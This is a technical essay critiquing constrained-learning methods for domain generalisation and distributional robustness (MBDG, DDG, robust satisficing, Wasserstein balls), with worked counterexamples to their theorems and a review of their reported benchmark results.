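All three sets of assumptions require a restricted range of predictions. A convex function bounded on the whole real line must be constant, so a non-constant loss can be both convex and bounded only on a limited range. *Everywhere Learning* lists the square loss and the negative log-likelihood as Lipschitz, which is right for the square loss when errors are bounded and for the negative log-likelihood as a function of the logits. Robey and colleagues also require the distance between two predictions to be zero only when they agree. KL satisfies this condition, but it can satisfy their Lipschitz condition only if the probabilities have a floor.

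That condition also wrongly bounds the change in the distance by the difference between two models' predictions at the original input x alone. If the models agree at x but differ at the transformed input, the condition implies that the distance stays the same, although it may change. A correct condition must include the differences at both inputs, and the network must be accurate on the transformed inputs as well. If each average error is at most ε and the distance has Lipschitz constant K in each prediction, the thresholds tighten by 2Kε. With K = 1, ε = 0.01 and a total multiplier of 20 for the tightened problem, the bound becomes 0.01 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.41 instead of 0.21.

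Zhang and colleagues have separate approximation errors, ε_s for the encoder of meaning and ε_g for the decoder's output. With constants K_ℓ for the loss and K_d for the distance, their bound is

(1 + λ) · max(K_ℓ ε_s, K_d ε_g)

where λ is the multiplier of the tightened problem. They compare this with (1 + λ) · max(K_ℓ, K_d) · ε_s for Robey and colleagues' method, and call theirs strictly tighter when the decoder's error vanishes. That is true for equal multipliers if K_d is larger than K_ℓ, but otherwise the two bounds are the same. In practice the multipliers belong to different problems and may also differ.

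Taking the maximum of the two errors makes the bound looser than necessary, because the multiplier λ only needs to apply to the error in the constraint. The five-step proof gives K_ℓ ε_s + λK_d ε_g. If K_ℓ ε_s is 0.05, K_d ε_g is 0.01 and λ is 20 in both versions, the bound falls from 1.05 to 0.25. *Everywhere Learning* separates the two errors in this way.

The units of the distance don't affect the product of K_d and λ. Zhang and colleagues measure the decoder's accuracy by Euclidean distance, but the distance in their limit is the sum of the absolute pixel differences, so K_d is √784 = 28 for a digit image with 784 pixels. Using the average difference instead would divide K_d by 784 and multiply λ by 784.

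Convexity is harder to secure in their method, because the distance may be convex in the reconstructed image but not in the outputs of the two encoders. Suppose the decoder multiplies two numbers and the correct result is 1. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both exact, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives about 1.56. Without convexity, strict feasibility doesn't guarantee the zero duality gap that their proof assumes. They also state the limit for almost every pair of images, but their dual problem has a single multiplier for the average distance, so the bound applies only to the average.

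*Everywhere Learning* requires the stronger form of closeness because it limits the loss at almost every input. The smooth curve with k ≈ 69 is within 0.01 of the jump on average, but its error next to the jump is close to 0.5, however large k is. When the limit is on the average loss in each environment, this error is harmless if few inputs lie near the jump. *Everywhere Learning* avoids jumps by comparing the network class with uniform limits of averages of its members. These uniform limits are continuous if the networks are.

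## Can invariance to domain changes serve as the constraint?

Checking whether a classifier meets a loss limit in a domain requires labelled data from that domain, which a new hospital has not supplied. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise the loss instead, and limit how much the classifier's predictions may change when an image takes on the appearance of another domain. Measuring this change requires no labels, but it needs a transformation that turns one hospital's image into the image another hospital would have produced. They call the approach Model-Based Domain Generalization (MBDG), where "model" refers to this transformation and not to the classifier.

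### From the worst case to a single risk

The theory starts from underlying inputs X with labels Y that belong to no particular domain, such as the tissue before anyone stains it. A function G turns them into what domain e records:

X_e = G(X, e)

Every domain therefore starts from the same distribution of tissue. Hospitals whose patients have tumours at different rates fall outside the theory.

The second assumption is that the change of domain leaves the label alone:

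P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y_e = y | X_e = G(x, e))

The risk in each domain then becomes an average over the same underlying data, and the min-max problem is

minimise over f: max_e E[ ℓ(f(G(X, e)), Y) ]

Now consider only classifiers that are G-invariant, meaning that f(G(x, e)) = f(x) for every domain e and almost every x. For these classifiers, we can replace f(G(X, e)) with f(X). The risk is then the same in every domain and the maximum disappears:

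minimise over f: R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every e and almost every x

In the earlier example with shape and colour, suppose G can give an object any colour. Invariance then forces the weight on colour to zero, which minimising the norm did not always do.

Restricting the choice to invariant classifiers does not raise the lowest achievable loss if an image has the same label probabilities in every domain. Let η(x) be this shared probability of a tumour given the image x. The second assumption then gives η(x) = η(G(x, e)), so the classifier that outputs η is invariant. With the log loss, it is also the best possible classifier in every domain.

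The formula for the second assumption also allows a harder case. If G turns digits upside down, a 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6, so the formula holds. The same image is then labelled 9 in the upright domain and 6 in the rotated one. An invariant classifier must give both shapes the same label, so if 6s and 9s are equally common, it is wrong half the time. No classifier has a lower worst-case error, because any gain in one domain is an equal loss in the other. Robey and colleagues mean to exclude such cases, since they describe the label distribution given the image as stable across domains, but their formula doesn't.

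### A margin, a dual and an algorithm

Exact invariance is hard to enforce, so Robey and colleagues allow a margin γ. Let d measure the distance between two predicted probability distributions, and write Δ_e for its average:

minimise over f: R(f), subject to Δ_e(f) = E[ d(f(X), f(G(X, e))) ] ≤ γ for every e

This problem leads back to loss limits. Take total variation as the distance and 1 − p as the loss, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right label. Moving a prediction by some distance changes this loss by at most that distance, so

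R_e(f) ≤ R(f) + γ

in every domain where the invariance limit holds. At MBDG's default margin of 0.025 in KL divergence, or at most 0.11 in total variation, a risk of 5% on the underlying data means a risk of at most about 16% in any such domain.

The Lagrangian has the usual form, R(f) + Σ_e λ_e (Δ_e(f) − γ). In the main text, however, Robey and colleagues require the multipliers of the population problem to sum to 1, which is correct for the epigraph form but not here. Under that requirement, the margin adds only the constant −γ to the Lagrangian, so it doesn't affect which model is selected.

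An example with one domain and one parameter shows the consequence. Let R(w) = 4(1 − w)², Δ(w) = w² and γ = 0.04. The constrained solution is w = 0.2, with a risk of 2.56 and a multiplier of 16. A multiplier of 1 gives w = 0.8, where the distance is 0.64, sixteen times the limit. The dual value is then 0.76, but under MBDG's theory it should be at least the true optimum of 2.56. The proofs in the appendix and the version for training data both allow any nonnegative multipliers, so the restriction looks like a mistake in the presentation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) repeats the restriction.

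Nobody can write down G for tissue staining, so MBDG learns an approximation. It uses MUNIT, a network that splits an image into its content and a code for its appearance. Combining the content with a new random code gives another version of the same image. Robey and colleagues train MUNIT on the pooled images from the training domains and then train the classifier as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
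2. Generate a second version of each image with a random appearance code.
3. Compute the average loss on the original images and the average KL divergence between the predictions for the two versions.
4. Take a gradient step on the loss plus λ times the divergence.
5. Raise λ if the divergence is above γ and lower it if the divergence is below, as in dual ascent.

The theory sets a limit for every domain, but this algorithm has a single multiplier and limits only the average over the generated images. An appearance that accounts for 5% of those images could have a divergence of 0.5 while the average stays within the margin of 0.025. Enforcing the limit in the worst domain would require a multiplier for each domain, which is possible for the training domains but not for the others.

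### What happened to the unseen domains?

Let P* be the smallest risk under exact invariance in all domains, and let D̂ be the dual value for a network with N samples and limits in the training domains only. The main theorem states that, with high probability,

|P* − D̂| ≤ Lγ + kε(1 + Σ_e μ_e) + O(√(log N / N))

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the value function, and the middle term is the approximation bound from the previous section, where k is the constant for the loss and the distance. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of training domains or on how similar they are to the other domains.

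The training domains replace the full set in a single step of the appendix. Let θ_all be the network that solves the problem with limits in all domains, and θ_tr the one that solves it on the sample with limits in the training domains. Write R̂ for the average loss on the sample. The proof first equates each dual value with the risk of its own solution, which already assumes that the network's problem has no duality gap. It then uses the chain

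R(θ_all) − R̂(θ_all) ≤ R(θ_all) − R̂(θ_tr) ≤ R(θ_tr) − R̂(θ_tr)

Both ends compare a network's risk with its average on the sample, and standard learning theory bounds that difference. The left inequality is reasonable, apart from sampling error, because θ_tr has fewer limits to meet and can reach a lower training loss. The right inequality requires R(θ_all) ≤ R(θ_tr). That would follow if θ_tr met the limits in every domain, but the proof gives no reason why it should, and supplying one is the problem of domain generalisation itself.

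The step can fail, as an example with the digits 6 and 9 shows. Suppose all training images are upright, the loss is 1 − p and the distance is total variation. A network can classify the upright digits perfectly, so D̂ = 0. With the rotated domain included, an invariant classifier has risk ½, and a margin of γ lowers this to ½ − γ/2. Hence P* = ½ and L = ½. At γ = 0.01, the right side of the theorem is 0.005 plus terms that vanish for a rich network and a large sample, but the true difference between P* and D̂ is 0.5.

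If we exclude such cases and assume that η is the same everywhere, the optimal values agree, though for a reason that has little to do with invariance. The classifier η then has the lowest possible log loss on the underlying data and is also invariant, so P* is the lowest loss achievable without any invariance limits. Ordinary training on enough underlying data approaches the same value. A network could reach it and still fail on every darkened image, because R doesn't include darkened images.

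The theorem compares optimal values. It does not bound the returned network's risk in an unseen domain or its distance from invariance there. Another theorem, on the training algorithm, bounds only the value of the Lagrangian after a given number of steps, so it has the same limitation. The evidence for MBDG in new domains therefore comes from its experiments.

### The results of 2021

The table gives accuracy in domains that were absent from training.

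| Dataset | ERM | Best method compared | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours at a new hospital | 73.3% | 73.3% (ERM) | 94.8% |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | 51.3% | 51.3% (ERM) | 52.3% |
| PACS, art, cartoons, photos and sketches | 83.0% | 83.7% (MTL) | 85.6% |
| VLCS, four collections of photographs | 77.2% | 78.7% (CORAL) | 77.9% |
| ColoredMNIST, coloured digits | 36.7% | 40.7% (DANN) | 68.5% |

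The tumour task suits the method unusually well, because the hospitals differ mainly in colour and brightness, and MUNIT learns to vary both. The standard deviation between runs was 0.4 points for MBDG and 9.9 for ERM. Robey and colleagues also kept the invariance limit but replaced MUNIT with ordinary image changes, such as random shifts in brightness and colour. Accuracy remained high, though the learned transformation did best. Much of the gain may therefore come from requiring invariance to colour, whether or not the transformation is learned.

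Robey and colleagues report a one-point gain in overall accuracy on the satellite data. They give no figure for the worst region, where ERM was right only about a third of the time in Sener and Koltun's experiments.

On PACS, nearly all of the improvement came from sketches, where MBDG reached 85.2% accuracy and ERM 74.8%. On art, MBDG reached 80.6%, below ERM's 83.2%. The lowest accuracy over the four domains still rose from 74.8% to 79.3%, a larger gain than the average accuracy showed.

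These figures date from 2021 and don't show how well the best methods of 2026 perform. Ordinary training, at least, has not caught up on the tumour task, where Vadlamani and colleagues reported in 2026 that it scored 67.3%.

The way researchers choose the final settings can matter as much as the method. For the two WILDS datasets, Camelyon17 and FMoW, Robey and colleagues used validation data from outside the training domains, which for the tumours meant the fourth hospital. For the other three datasets, they left out each training domain in turn and kept the settings that did best on the domain left out. The test domain did not influence the choice in either case. Zhang and colleagues, when testing their own method, chose settings with validation data from the test domain, and ERM then reached 87.2% on PACS. The change of protocol raised ERM by 4.2 points, more than MBDG's lead over it.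 *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared many methods in a common test suite, and it also found ERM competitive and stressed the importance of the selection rule.

### Coloured digits and the learned multiplier

ColoredMNIST violates the theory's assumptions because the label influences the colour. In its three domains, the colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases. The shape gives the right label in 75% of cases in every domain, which is the best a classifier can do without using colour. MUNIT recolours a digit without regard to its label, so the invariance limit discourages the classifier from using colour even though the theorem doesn't apply.

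The invariance constraint also helps with model selection. When the test domain is the one with 10% agreement, a classifier that uses colour does well in both remaining domains, where colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of cases. Choosing the settings by holding out one of these domains therefore favours a classifier that relies on colour, which is wrong for the test domain. MBDG already limits how much each candidate may depend on colour.

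Robey and colleagues compared several variants. "Augmentation" here means adding the loss on the transformed images to the objective.

| Method | Test domain with 90% agreement | With 80% | With 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Augmentation only | 72.0% | 50.7% | 22.5% | 48.3% |
| Fixed weight and augmentation | 73.3% | 73.7% | 27.2% | 58.1% |
| Learned multiplier and augmentation | 72.7% | 71.4% | 33.2% | 59.0% |
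| Learned multiplier (MBDG) | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

"Model-Based Domain Generalization" presents MBDG's ten-point lead over the fixed-weight version as evidence for learning the multiplier. With the fixed weight, the divergence between predictions stayed well above the limit of 0.025, whereas the learned multiplier rose until the limit was met. But according to the paper's pseudocode, the fixed-weight version also trains on transformed images, while MBDG computes its loss only on the originals. When both versions use augmentation, which is the closer comparison, the learned multiplier leads by 0.9 points. Most of the ten points could therefore come from leaving out the augmentation. The experiment is stronger evidence for some kind of invariance penalty than for a hard limit.

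### Separating meaning from style

Zhang and colleagues want to avoid two of MBDG's requirements as they see them, a transformation trained in advance and labels that record each image's domain. Their method, Disentanglement-constrained Domain Generalization (DDG), trains its encoders for meaning and style together with the classifier. With s(x) for the meaning of one image, v(x′) for the style of another and Dec for the decoder, the problem is

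minimise the classification loss based on s(x), subject to d(x, Dec(s(x), v(x′))) ≤ γ for almost every pair x, x′

They assume that the label depends only on the meaning and that some pair of encoders meets the limit with some margin. The second image can come from the same domain or a different one, so the style can include differences within a hospital as well as between hospitals.

However, the limit compares the reconstruction with the original image, including its style. Suppose an image consists of a content and a brightness of 0 or 1, and the reconstruction must be within 0.25 of the original. If s keeps only the content, the decoder receives the brightness of x′ but not that of x. It would have to produce a brightness near 0 for some originals and near 1 for others from the same information, which is impossible, so s must store the brightness too. At γ = 0, s must store the whole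 image.

A larger margin lets s discard the style, but it may also let s discard a small detail that determines the label. The reconstruction limit alone therefore doesn't separate meaning from style. Zhang and colleagues show convincing images with exchanged styles, but they also trained the network to produce realistic images and to restore the originals when the styles of two images are exchanged twice.

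DDG's algorithm, as written, also departs from dual ascent. It replaces any negative excess with zero before updating the multiplier, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. The multiplier therefore acts as a penalty weight that grows until the reconstructions are close enough and then stays there.

In the results below, each domain served in turn as the test domain.

| Dataset | ERM | DDG | DDG with generated training images |
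|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| PACS | 87.2% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| VLCS | 77.8% | 80.0% | 80.7% |

The gains over ERM are consistent but small. On VLCS, another method, CDANN, reached 80.2%, slightly more than DDG without generated images. All these figures come from settings chosen with data from the test domain, so they show what a method can achieve when someone already has labelled images from the new hospital.

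The tumour results depend heavily on the protocol. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ERM was 94.8% accurate with the fifth hospital held out, whereas in the WILDS experiments it scored between 70% and 73% at the fifth hospital. Zhang and colleagues trained on four hospitals instead of three, used a different network and selected it with test-domain data. DDG's 96.6% is therefore not evidence that it outperforms MBDG, which scored 94.8%.

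Zhang and colleagues also ran MBDG's code on PACS under their own protocol:

| Method | Art | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBDG | 82.0% | 78.4% | 93.9% | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| MBDG with a fixed weight | 84.9% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| DDG | 88.9% | 85.0% | 97.2% | 84.3% | 88.9% |

The printed average for MBDG is 85.8%, but its four accuracies average 84.8%. The fixed weight beat the learned multiplier by 2.5 points here, whereas the learned multiplier did better on coloured digits. MBDG also did worse than ERM. It may not have been tuned well in the rerun, since its accuracy on photos was 3.1 points below the original result even though the selection rule was more generous.

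Zhang and colleagues attribute DDG's lead partly to its ability to capture variation within domains without domain labels. But the MBDG algorithm, as Robey and colleagues describe it, also makes little use of domain labels. It draws images from the pooled data and has one multiplier, although the PACS experiments used several transformation networks.

### If the learned transformation is wrong

MBDG's theorem assumes the true transformation G, and its bound has no term for the error of a learned one, Ĝ. We can add such a term if we know how fast the classifier's predictions change with the image. Let M be the largest change in total variation per unit of change in the image, and let δ_e be the average distance between Ĝ(X, e) and G(X, e). If the limit holds for the learned transformation, the triangle inequality gives

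E[ TV(f(X), f(G(X, e))) ] ≤ γ + Mδ_e

With γ = 0.05, M = 10 and δ_e = 0.03, the guarantee weakens from 0.05 to 0.35. MBDG doesn't limit M, and δ_e can't be estimated for an unseen hospital because there are no images from it.

We can't detect the error from the measured divergence, because that depends on Ĝ too. If Ĝ returned every image unchanged, the divergence would be zero, the multiplier would fall to zero and MBDG would become ordinary training. If Ĝ turned every image into random noise, the damage would be greater, because the classifier would have to give nearly the same prediction for an image as for unrelated noise, so its predictions could hardly vary. With two equally common labels and a total variation limit of γ, it would give the wrong label an average probability of at least ½ − γ, or 40% for γ = 0.1.

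A subtler error occurs when the transformation sometimes removes the tumour along with the stain. The invariance limit then pushes the classifier to treat some tumours as healthy tissue, while the loss on the original images penalises this. A high multiplier together with a high training loss can therefore indicate that the transformation changes labels.

Robey tested how the quality of the transformation affects a related method, which trains on transformed images and has no invariance limit. He trained a network to change the contrast of images, saved it at eight points between 10 and 4,000 training steps, and trained a classifier with each version. After 10 steps the network produced only noise, and the classifier did about as well as one trained without it. The classifiers became more robust as the transformation improved. With an invariance limit, the noise would probably have harmed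 the classifier.

A learned transformation can also help on a dataset other than the one it was learned from. Robey learned changes in brightness from one set of street signs and used them to train a classifier on daylight photographs from another. The classifier's accuracy on darkened signs was 73.0%, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training. On overexposed signs, the same transformation made almost no difference, with 65.9% compared with 66.0%. Even for a change as simple as brightness, the benefit depended on whether the new images were darker or brighter than the training images.

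For hospitals, one could check the transformation Ĝ by staining neighbouring sections of the same tissue at two laboratories. Comparing the classifier's predictions for the two images would measure how sensitive it is to the change of laboratory, without using Ĝ or tumour labels.

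## What if there are too many environments to list?

Setting a loss limit for every environment requires a list of environments, such as hospitals. No list can cover every angle a camera might point at, or every way a population might drift away from the training data. One remedy is to describe each environment by a number, such as the camera angle, and assume that similar angles have similar risks. Another is to measure how far a new distribution is from the training data and allow a higher loss at greater distances.

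### Limits at every angle

Suppose the environments are the angles e in some range, all with the threshold τ. The constrained form is then

minimise over f: Ω(f), subject to R_e(f) ≤ τ for every angle e

In its Lagrangian, an integral replaces the sum over environments:

L(f, λ) = Ω(f) + ∫ (R_e(f) − τ) dλ(e)

The multiplier λ is now a measure, which gives a nonnegative weight to every set of angles. It can spread this weight over a range or concentrate it on single angles. In the min-max form the total weight must be 1, so λ is a probability distribution over environments.

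Suppose the running example has an environment for every e between 1 and 3, with risk (w − e)². At τ = 2.25, w must lie within 1.5 of every e. The solution is still w = 1.5, and the measure puts its entire weight of 0.5 on e = 3. Such concentration is typical of convex problems. At the solution, the weighted gradients of the risks must cancel the gradient of the regulariser, and with p parameters, p environments are enough for that, which tells us little about a network with millions of parameters.

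A grid turns the problem back into one with a finite list. Suppose the model's risk changes by at most K per degree, and let ρ be the largest distance from any angle to the nearest grid point. If the model meets the limit at every grid point, then for any angle e with nearest grid point g,

R_e(f) ≤ R_g(f) + K·|e − g| ≤ τ + Kρ

A grid point every 15 degrees makes ρ 7.5, so with K = 0.01 the risk can exceed τ by at most 0.075. To keep the risk at or below 0.2 everywhere, a designer can set the limit at the grid points to 0.125. If the tightened grid problem has no duality gap and its multipliers add up to 2, the tightening raises the minimum value of the regulariser by at most 0.075 × 2 = 0.15.

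The weak point is K, which depends on the trained model. A network could have a risk of 0.1 at every multiple of 15 degrees and 0.4 halfway between them. Its K would be about 0.063, and the bound would allow a risk of up to 0.57. Testing at intermediate angles can expose such peaks, but a guarantee requires a bound on how fast the predictions change with the image.

The grid also grows quickly with the number of quantities. A full circle needs 24 points at this spacing, while three quantities with 24 values each need 13,824. Sampling environments at random can avoid this growth, but the guarantee then covers most environments instead of all.

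### Every small change to an image

Image classifiers can fail after changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a grid over all small changes is out of the question. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, look for the most robust classifier among those that do well on unchanged images:

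minimise over f: E[ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ≤ τ

Here δ is any permitted change to the image. In epigraph form, each example has its own variable t(x, y) and infinitely many limits, ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ≤ t(x, y) for every δ. The multipliers for one example then form a probability density over changes. Finding the density with the highest expected loss is a linear problem, whereas finding the single worst change is generally a non-concave problem, so a search can stop at a change that isn't the worst.

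The solution they propose gives each change a density of

max(0, ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − μ) / γ

where γ is positive and μ makes the density integrate to 1. They present this as an exact maximiser for some γ, but in general it only approaches the maximum. Suppose δ is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss equals δ, so the worst loss is 1. With μ = 0 the density is 2δ and the expected loss is 2/3. With μ = 0.7 the expected loss is 0.9. It reaches 1 only in the limit as γ goes to zero, when the density collapses onto the worst change.

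Their algorithm uses μ = 0, so it aims to sample changes in proportion to the loss they cause. It repeatedly moves the change δ in the direction that raises the logarithm of the loss, adds random noise, and brings the result back into the permitted set. Without the noise, this is essentially the standard attack, projected gradient ascent. The algorithm then updates the classifier with a gradient step on its loss on the changed images plus ν times its loss on the originals, and adjusts the multiplier ν by dual ascent.

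The table gives their 2021 results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack took 20 gradient steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| MART, the best earlier method under attack | 78.9% | 49.8% |
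| Learned multiplier, τ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Learned multiplier, τ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Learned multiplier, τ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed weight, ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed weight, ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

The table only weakly supports the conclusion by Robey, Chamon and colleagues that the method's robustness relies on updating the multiplier. A fixed weight of 0.1 beat the learned multiplier with τ = 0.5 on both measures. No fixed weight matched the 51.7%, but they tried none below 0.1, where training would put more emphasis on robustness. The accuracies under attack are also upper bounds on the true robustness, since a 20-step search can miss the worst change.

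The limits at almost every input in *Everywhere Learning* are a later case of infinitely many constraints.

### Distance from the data

The second kind of infinite family contains every distribution close to the training sample in Wasserstein distance. If two distributions P and Q are pictured as piles of sand, a transport plan specifies how much sand to move from each place to each other place to turn P into Q. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the average distance the sand moves under the plan that minimises this average. If a tenth of a hospital's images become darker by 0.5 and the rest stay the same, the new distribution is at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from the old one.

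Let P̂ be the distribution that puts equal weight on the n training examples z_1 to z_n, and write ℓ(z) for the model's loss on example z. A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions within a distance r of P̂. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, give the dual formula for the worst expected loss in the ball:

min over k ≥ 0 of: kr + (1/n) Σ_i max over z of [ ℓ(z) − k‖z − z_i‖ ]

The multiplier k is a penalty per unit of distance. An opponent moves each example to wherever the loss minus the penalty for the move is largest. Any k gives an upper bound, because the opponent's total movement is at most r, so the total penalty is at most kr. The formula is exact if the possible examples form a closed convex set and the loss meets mild conditions.

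If the loss is convex in z, with smallest Lipschitz constant K_f, and z can take any value, the worst expected loss has a simple form:

average training loss + r·K_f

The worst loss can't be higher, because moving the examples by an average distance of r raises the average loss by at most r·K_f. The opponent can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of nearly K_f from one point to another. Because the loss is convex, its slope never decreases in that direction, so it keeps rising at least that fast beyond the second point. Along parallel lines from any training example, the loss eventually rises at nearly K_f too. The opponent can therefore move a share r/s of the data by a distance s in that direction. The average movement is r, and for large s the average loss rises by nearly r·K_f.

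The opponent therefore does most harm by moving a tiny share of the data very far. With the square loss, this would make the worst expected loss infinite, since the loss grows faster than the distance. For such losses, *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2022) uses distances based on higher powers of the movement. In one of its examples, the only data point is 0, the loss is (z − 1)² for z ≥ 0, and the average squared movement is at most 1. Moving all the data together keeps the loss at or below 1, but moving a tiny share of it far away brings the expected loss close to 2.

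For linear regression with the absolute error |y − β·x|, fixed labels and Euclidean distance between inputs, K_f is the norm ‖β‖. Protecting against a ball of radius r then means minimising the average error plus r‖β‖ (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024, *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*). The norm penalty measures how much the model's error can grow when inputs move. Its value depends on the units of the inputs, which is why the classifier in the earlier example relied more on colour when colour had a larger scale in the data.

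### Robust satisficing

A ball gives no protection outside its radius. Long and colleagues instead choose an acceptable loss τ and allow it to grow with the distance from the data, as slowly as possible:

minimise over f and k ≥ 0: k, subject to E_P[ℓ] ≤ τ + k·W(P, P̂) for every distribution P

They call the smallest k the fragility of the model. Taking P = P̂ shows that the average training loss must be at most τ. By the same reasoning as for the ball, the infinitely many limits amount to one:

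(1/n) Σ_i max over z of [ ℓ(z) − k‖z − z_i‖ ] ≤ τ

Suppose again that the loss is convex and Lipschitz and z can take any value. If k is below K_f, the loss rises faster than the price in some direction and the left side is infinite. If k is at least K_f, moving an example never pays, and the left side is the average training loss. Robust satisficing therefore becomes

minimise over f: K_f, subject to average training loss ≤ τ

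This is the constrained form with the Lipschitz constant as its regulariser. With several environments, we can give each sample P̂_e its own threshold τ_e and use a common k. The limits then reduce to an average loss of at most τ_e in every environment. If one sample's threshold is 0.2 and K_f is 0.5, a new hospital whose distribution is 0.3 from that sample has a risk of at most 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. Measuring that distance, however, requires data from the new hospital.

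The equivalence fails when inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. For example, the model w·x with w = 1.5 has an absolute error of 1.5 on a training example with x = 1 and y = 3, and the Lipschitz constant of this loss is also 1.5. If x must stay between 0.9 and 2, the loss can rise only to 1.65. At τ = 1.6, a fragility of (1.65 − 1.6)/0.1 = 0.5 is enough. Having a training loss below the threshold helps here because the opponent can't move a small share of the data arbitrarily far. Ramachandra and colleagues note that nonlinear losses on bounded inputs remain hard to handle exactly.

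### Fix the radius or the loss?

In the convex case with unbounded inputs, fixing a radius gives the weighted sum of the Tikhonov form, and fixing the loss gives the Morozov form. Both can produce the same models, but the solution changes differently as the designer varies the radius or the loss limit. In the regression example with unbounded inputs, fixing the radius r means minimising |3 − w| + r|w|. The solution is w = 3 for every r below 1 and w = 0 for every r above 1. At r = 1, all values between 0 and 3 are optimal. With a loss limit of 1.5, the solution is w = 1.5, and it moves gradually as the limit changes.

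| How the designer chooses w | w | Training loss | Worst loss at distance 0.5 | Worst loss at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Loss limit 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Radius 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A correct radius gives the lowest worst-case loss at that distance. But if the shift turns out to be 2 instead of the expected 0.5, the satisficing model does better than the model with a radius of 0.5.

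Long and colleagues emphasise that the two approaches generally have different families of solutions. In their example, a company can order stock for several locations in advance at a cost of 1 per unit, or wait for demand and pay 2 per unit for emergency deliveries. With 10 locations and a limit on total demand of up to four times what one location can need, the robust plan is to order nothing, since demand may always arise somewhere else. Under satisficing, the company orders some stock at every positive cost target they consider.

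The demand in that example is a single point that the opponent moves as a whole. If the opponent may choose a distribution instead, it can mix distributions at different distances, so the worst loss is a concave function of the radius. When the worst loss is also convex in the decision, each satisficing solution is optimal for some radius under standard conditions. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) credits Wang and colleagues (2025) with proving that the two families of solutions coincide for Wasserstein distance and convex objectives.

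The equivalence can fail when the problem is not convex in the decision. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample in which one solution is optimal for every radius up to 1, another is optimal for every radius from 1 upwards, and the only satisficing solution is a third. The earlier example with models A, B and C behaves the same way if their regularisers are Lipschitz constants. Minimising the loss plus r times the constant picks B for r below 2 and A for r above 2. Because of the duality gap found earlier, it never picks C, which is the satisficing solution at τ = 1.

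Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, study a version with forecasts in place of distributions. They use a quantile of the forecast errors on held-out data to choose a radius that covers, say, 95% of new errors. Under conditions that include convexity, they match each radius to a loss target and show that the fragility k is the rate at which the worst loss rises as the radius grows. In the regression problem, that rate is the Lipschitz constant of the chosen model.

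### Which choice does better on new data?

Li, Xu and Zhan compared the two approaches in a simulated regression with two features. The true coefficients were (2, −1) in the training data and (1.8, −0.9) in the test data. One approach required choosing a radius, and the other, satisficing, required choosing the ratio of the permitted loss to the lowest possible training loss. At their best settings, the two had similar errors, as expected of methods that share the same solutions. Within 15% of the best setting, however, the mean squared error rose to as much as 0.30 for the radius approach, compared with 0.125 for satisficing.

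The experiment supports the claim that a loss limit is easier to tune, but the shift suits both methods unusually well. It shrinks all the coefficients by 10%, and a norm penalty also shrinks coefficients. If the coefficients had grown by 10%, shrinking them would have done harm. The distance in this experiment also allows only the inputs to move, while the change in coefficients changes the distribution of the labels as well. The test distribution is therefore infinitely far from the training distribution, and the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover it.

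Ramachandra and colleagues report that Sim and colleagues (2021) found that satisficing generally performed better than a fixed radius on well-known datasets when both settings were chosen by cross-validation. Where the two methods give the same set of solutions as their settings vary, such an advantage can only come from the choice of setting.

In *From Optimization to Satisficing*, Ma, Lu and Long (2026) studied pricing by a seller who doesn't know the distribution of what buyers are willing to pay. Satisficing and using a fixed radius lead to the same family of randomised prices, and the two approaches are identical when the radius and the revenue target satisfy a certain condition. In simulations, satisficing earned more when most buyers placed a low value on the product or when the radius was small, and a fixed radius earned more otherwise.

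The theory has improved since 2024. For a relative tolerance ε, Li, Xu and Zhan bounded the excess loss on a target distribution at distance D from the source by

ε·J + (2 + ε)·L·D + a sampling error of order L·n^(−1/m)

where J is the lowest possible loss on the target, L is a Lipschitz constant valid for all models, and m is the number of variables, if there are more than two. With 10 variables, halving the sampling error takes 1,024 times as much data. The bound also gets worse as ε grows, so it can't explain why any tolerance would help.

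Li, Mao and colleagues fix both problems for bounded data and losses. Their sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, although it still grows with the diameter of the data space. The remaining terms, apart from a difference between the best losses on source and target that all methods share, are

- L·D for ERM
- L times the distance from the target to the ball, plus the cost of the radius, for a fixed radius
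- k·D + ε for satisficing, where ε is now the absolute increase in the permitted training loss

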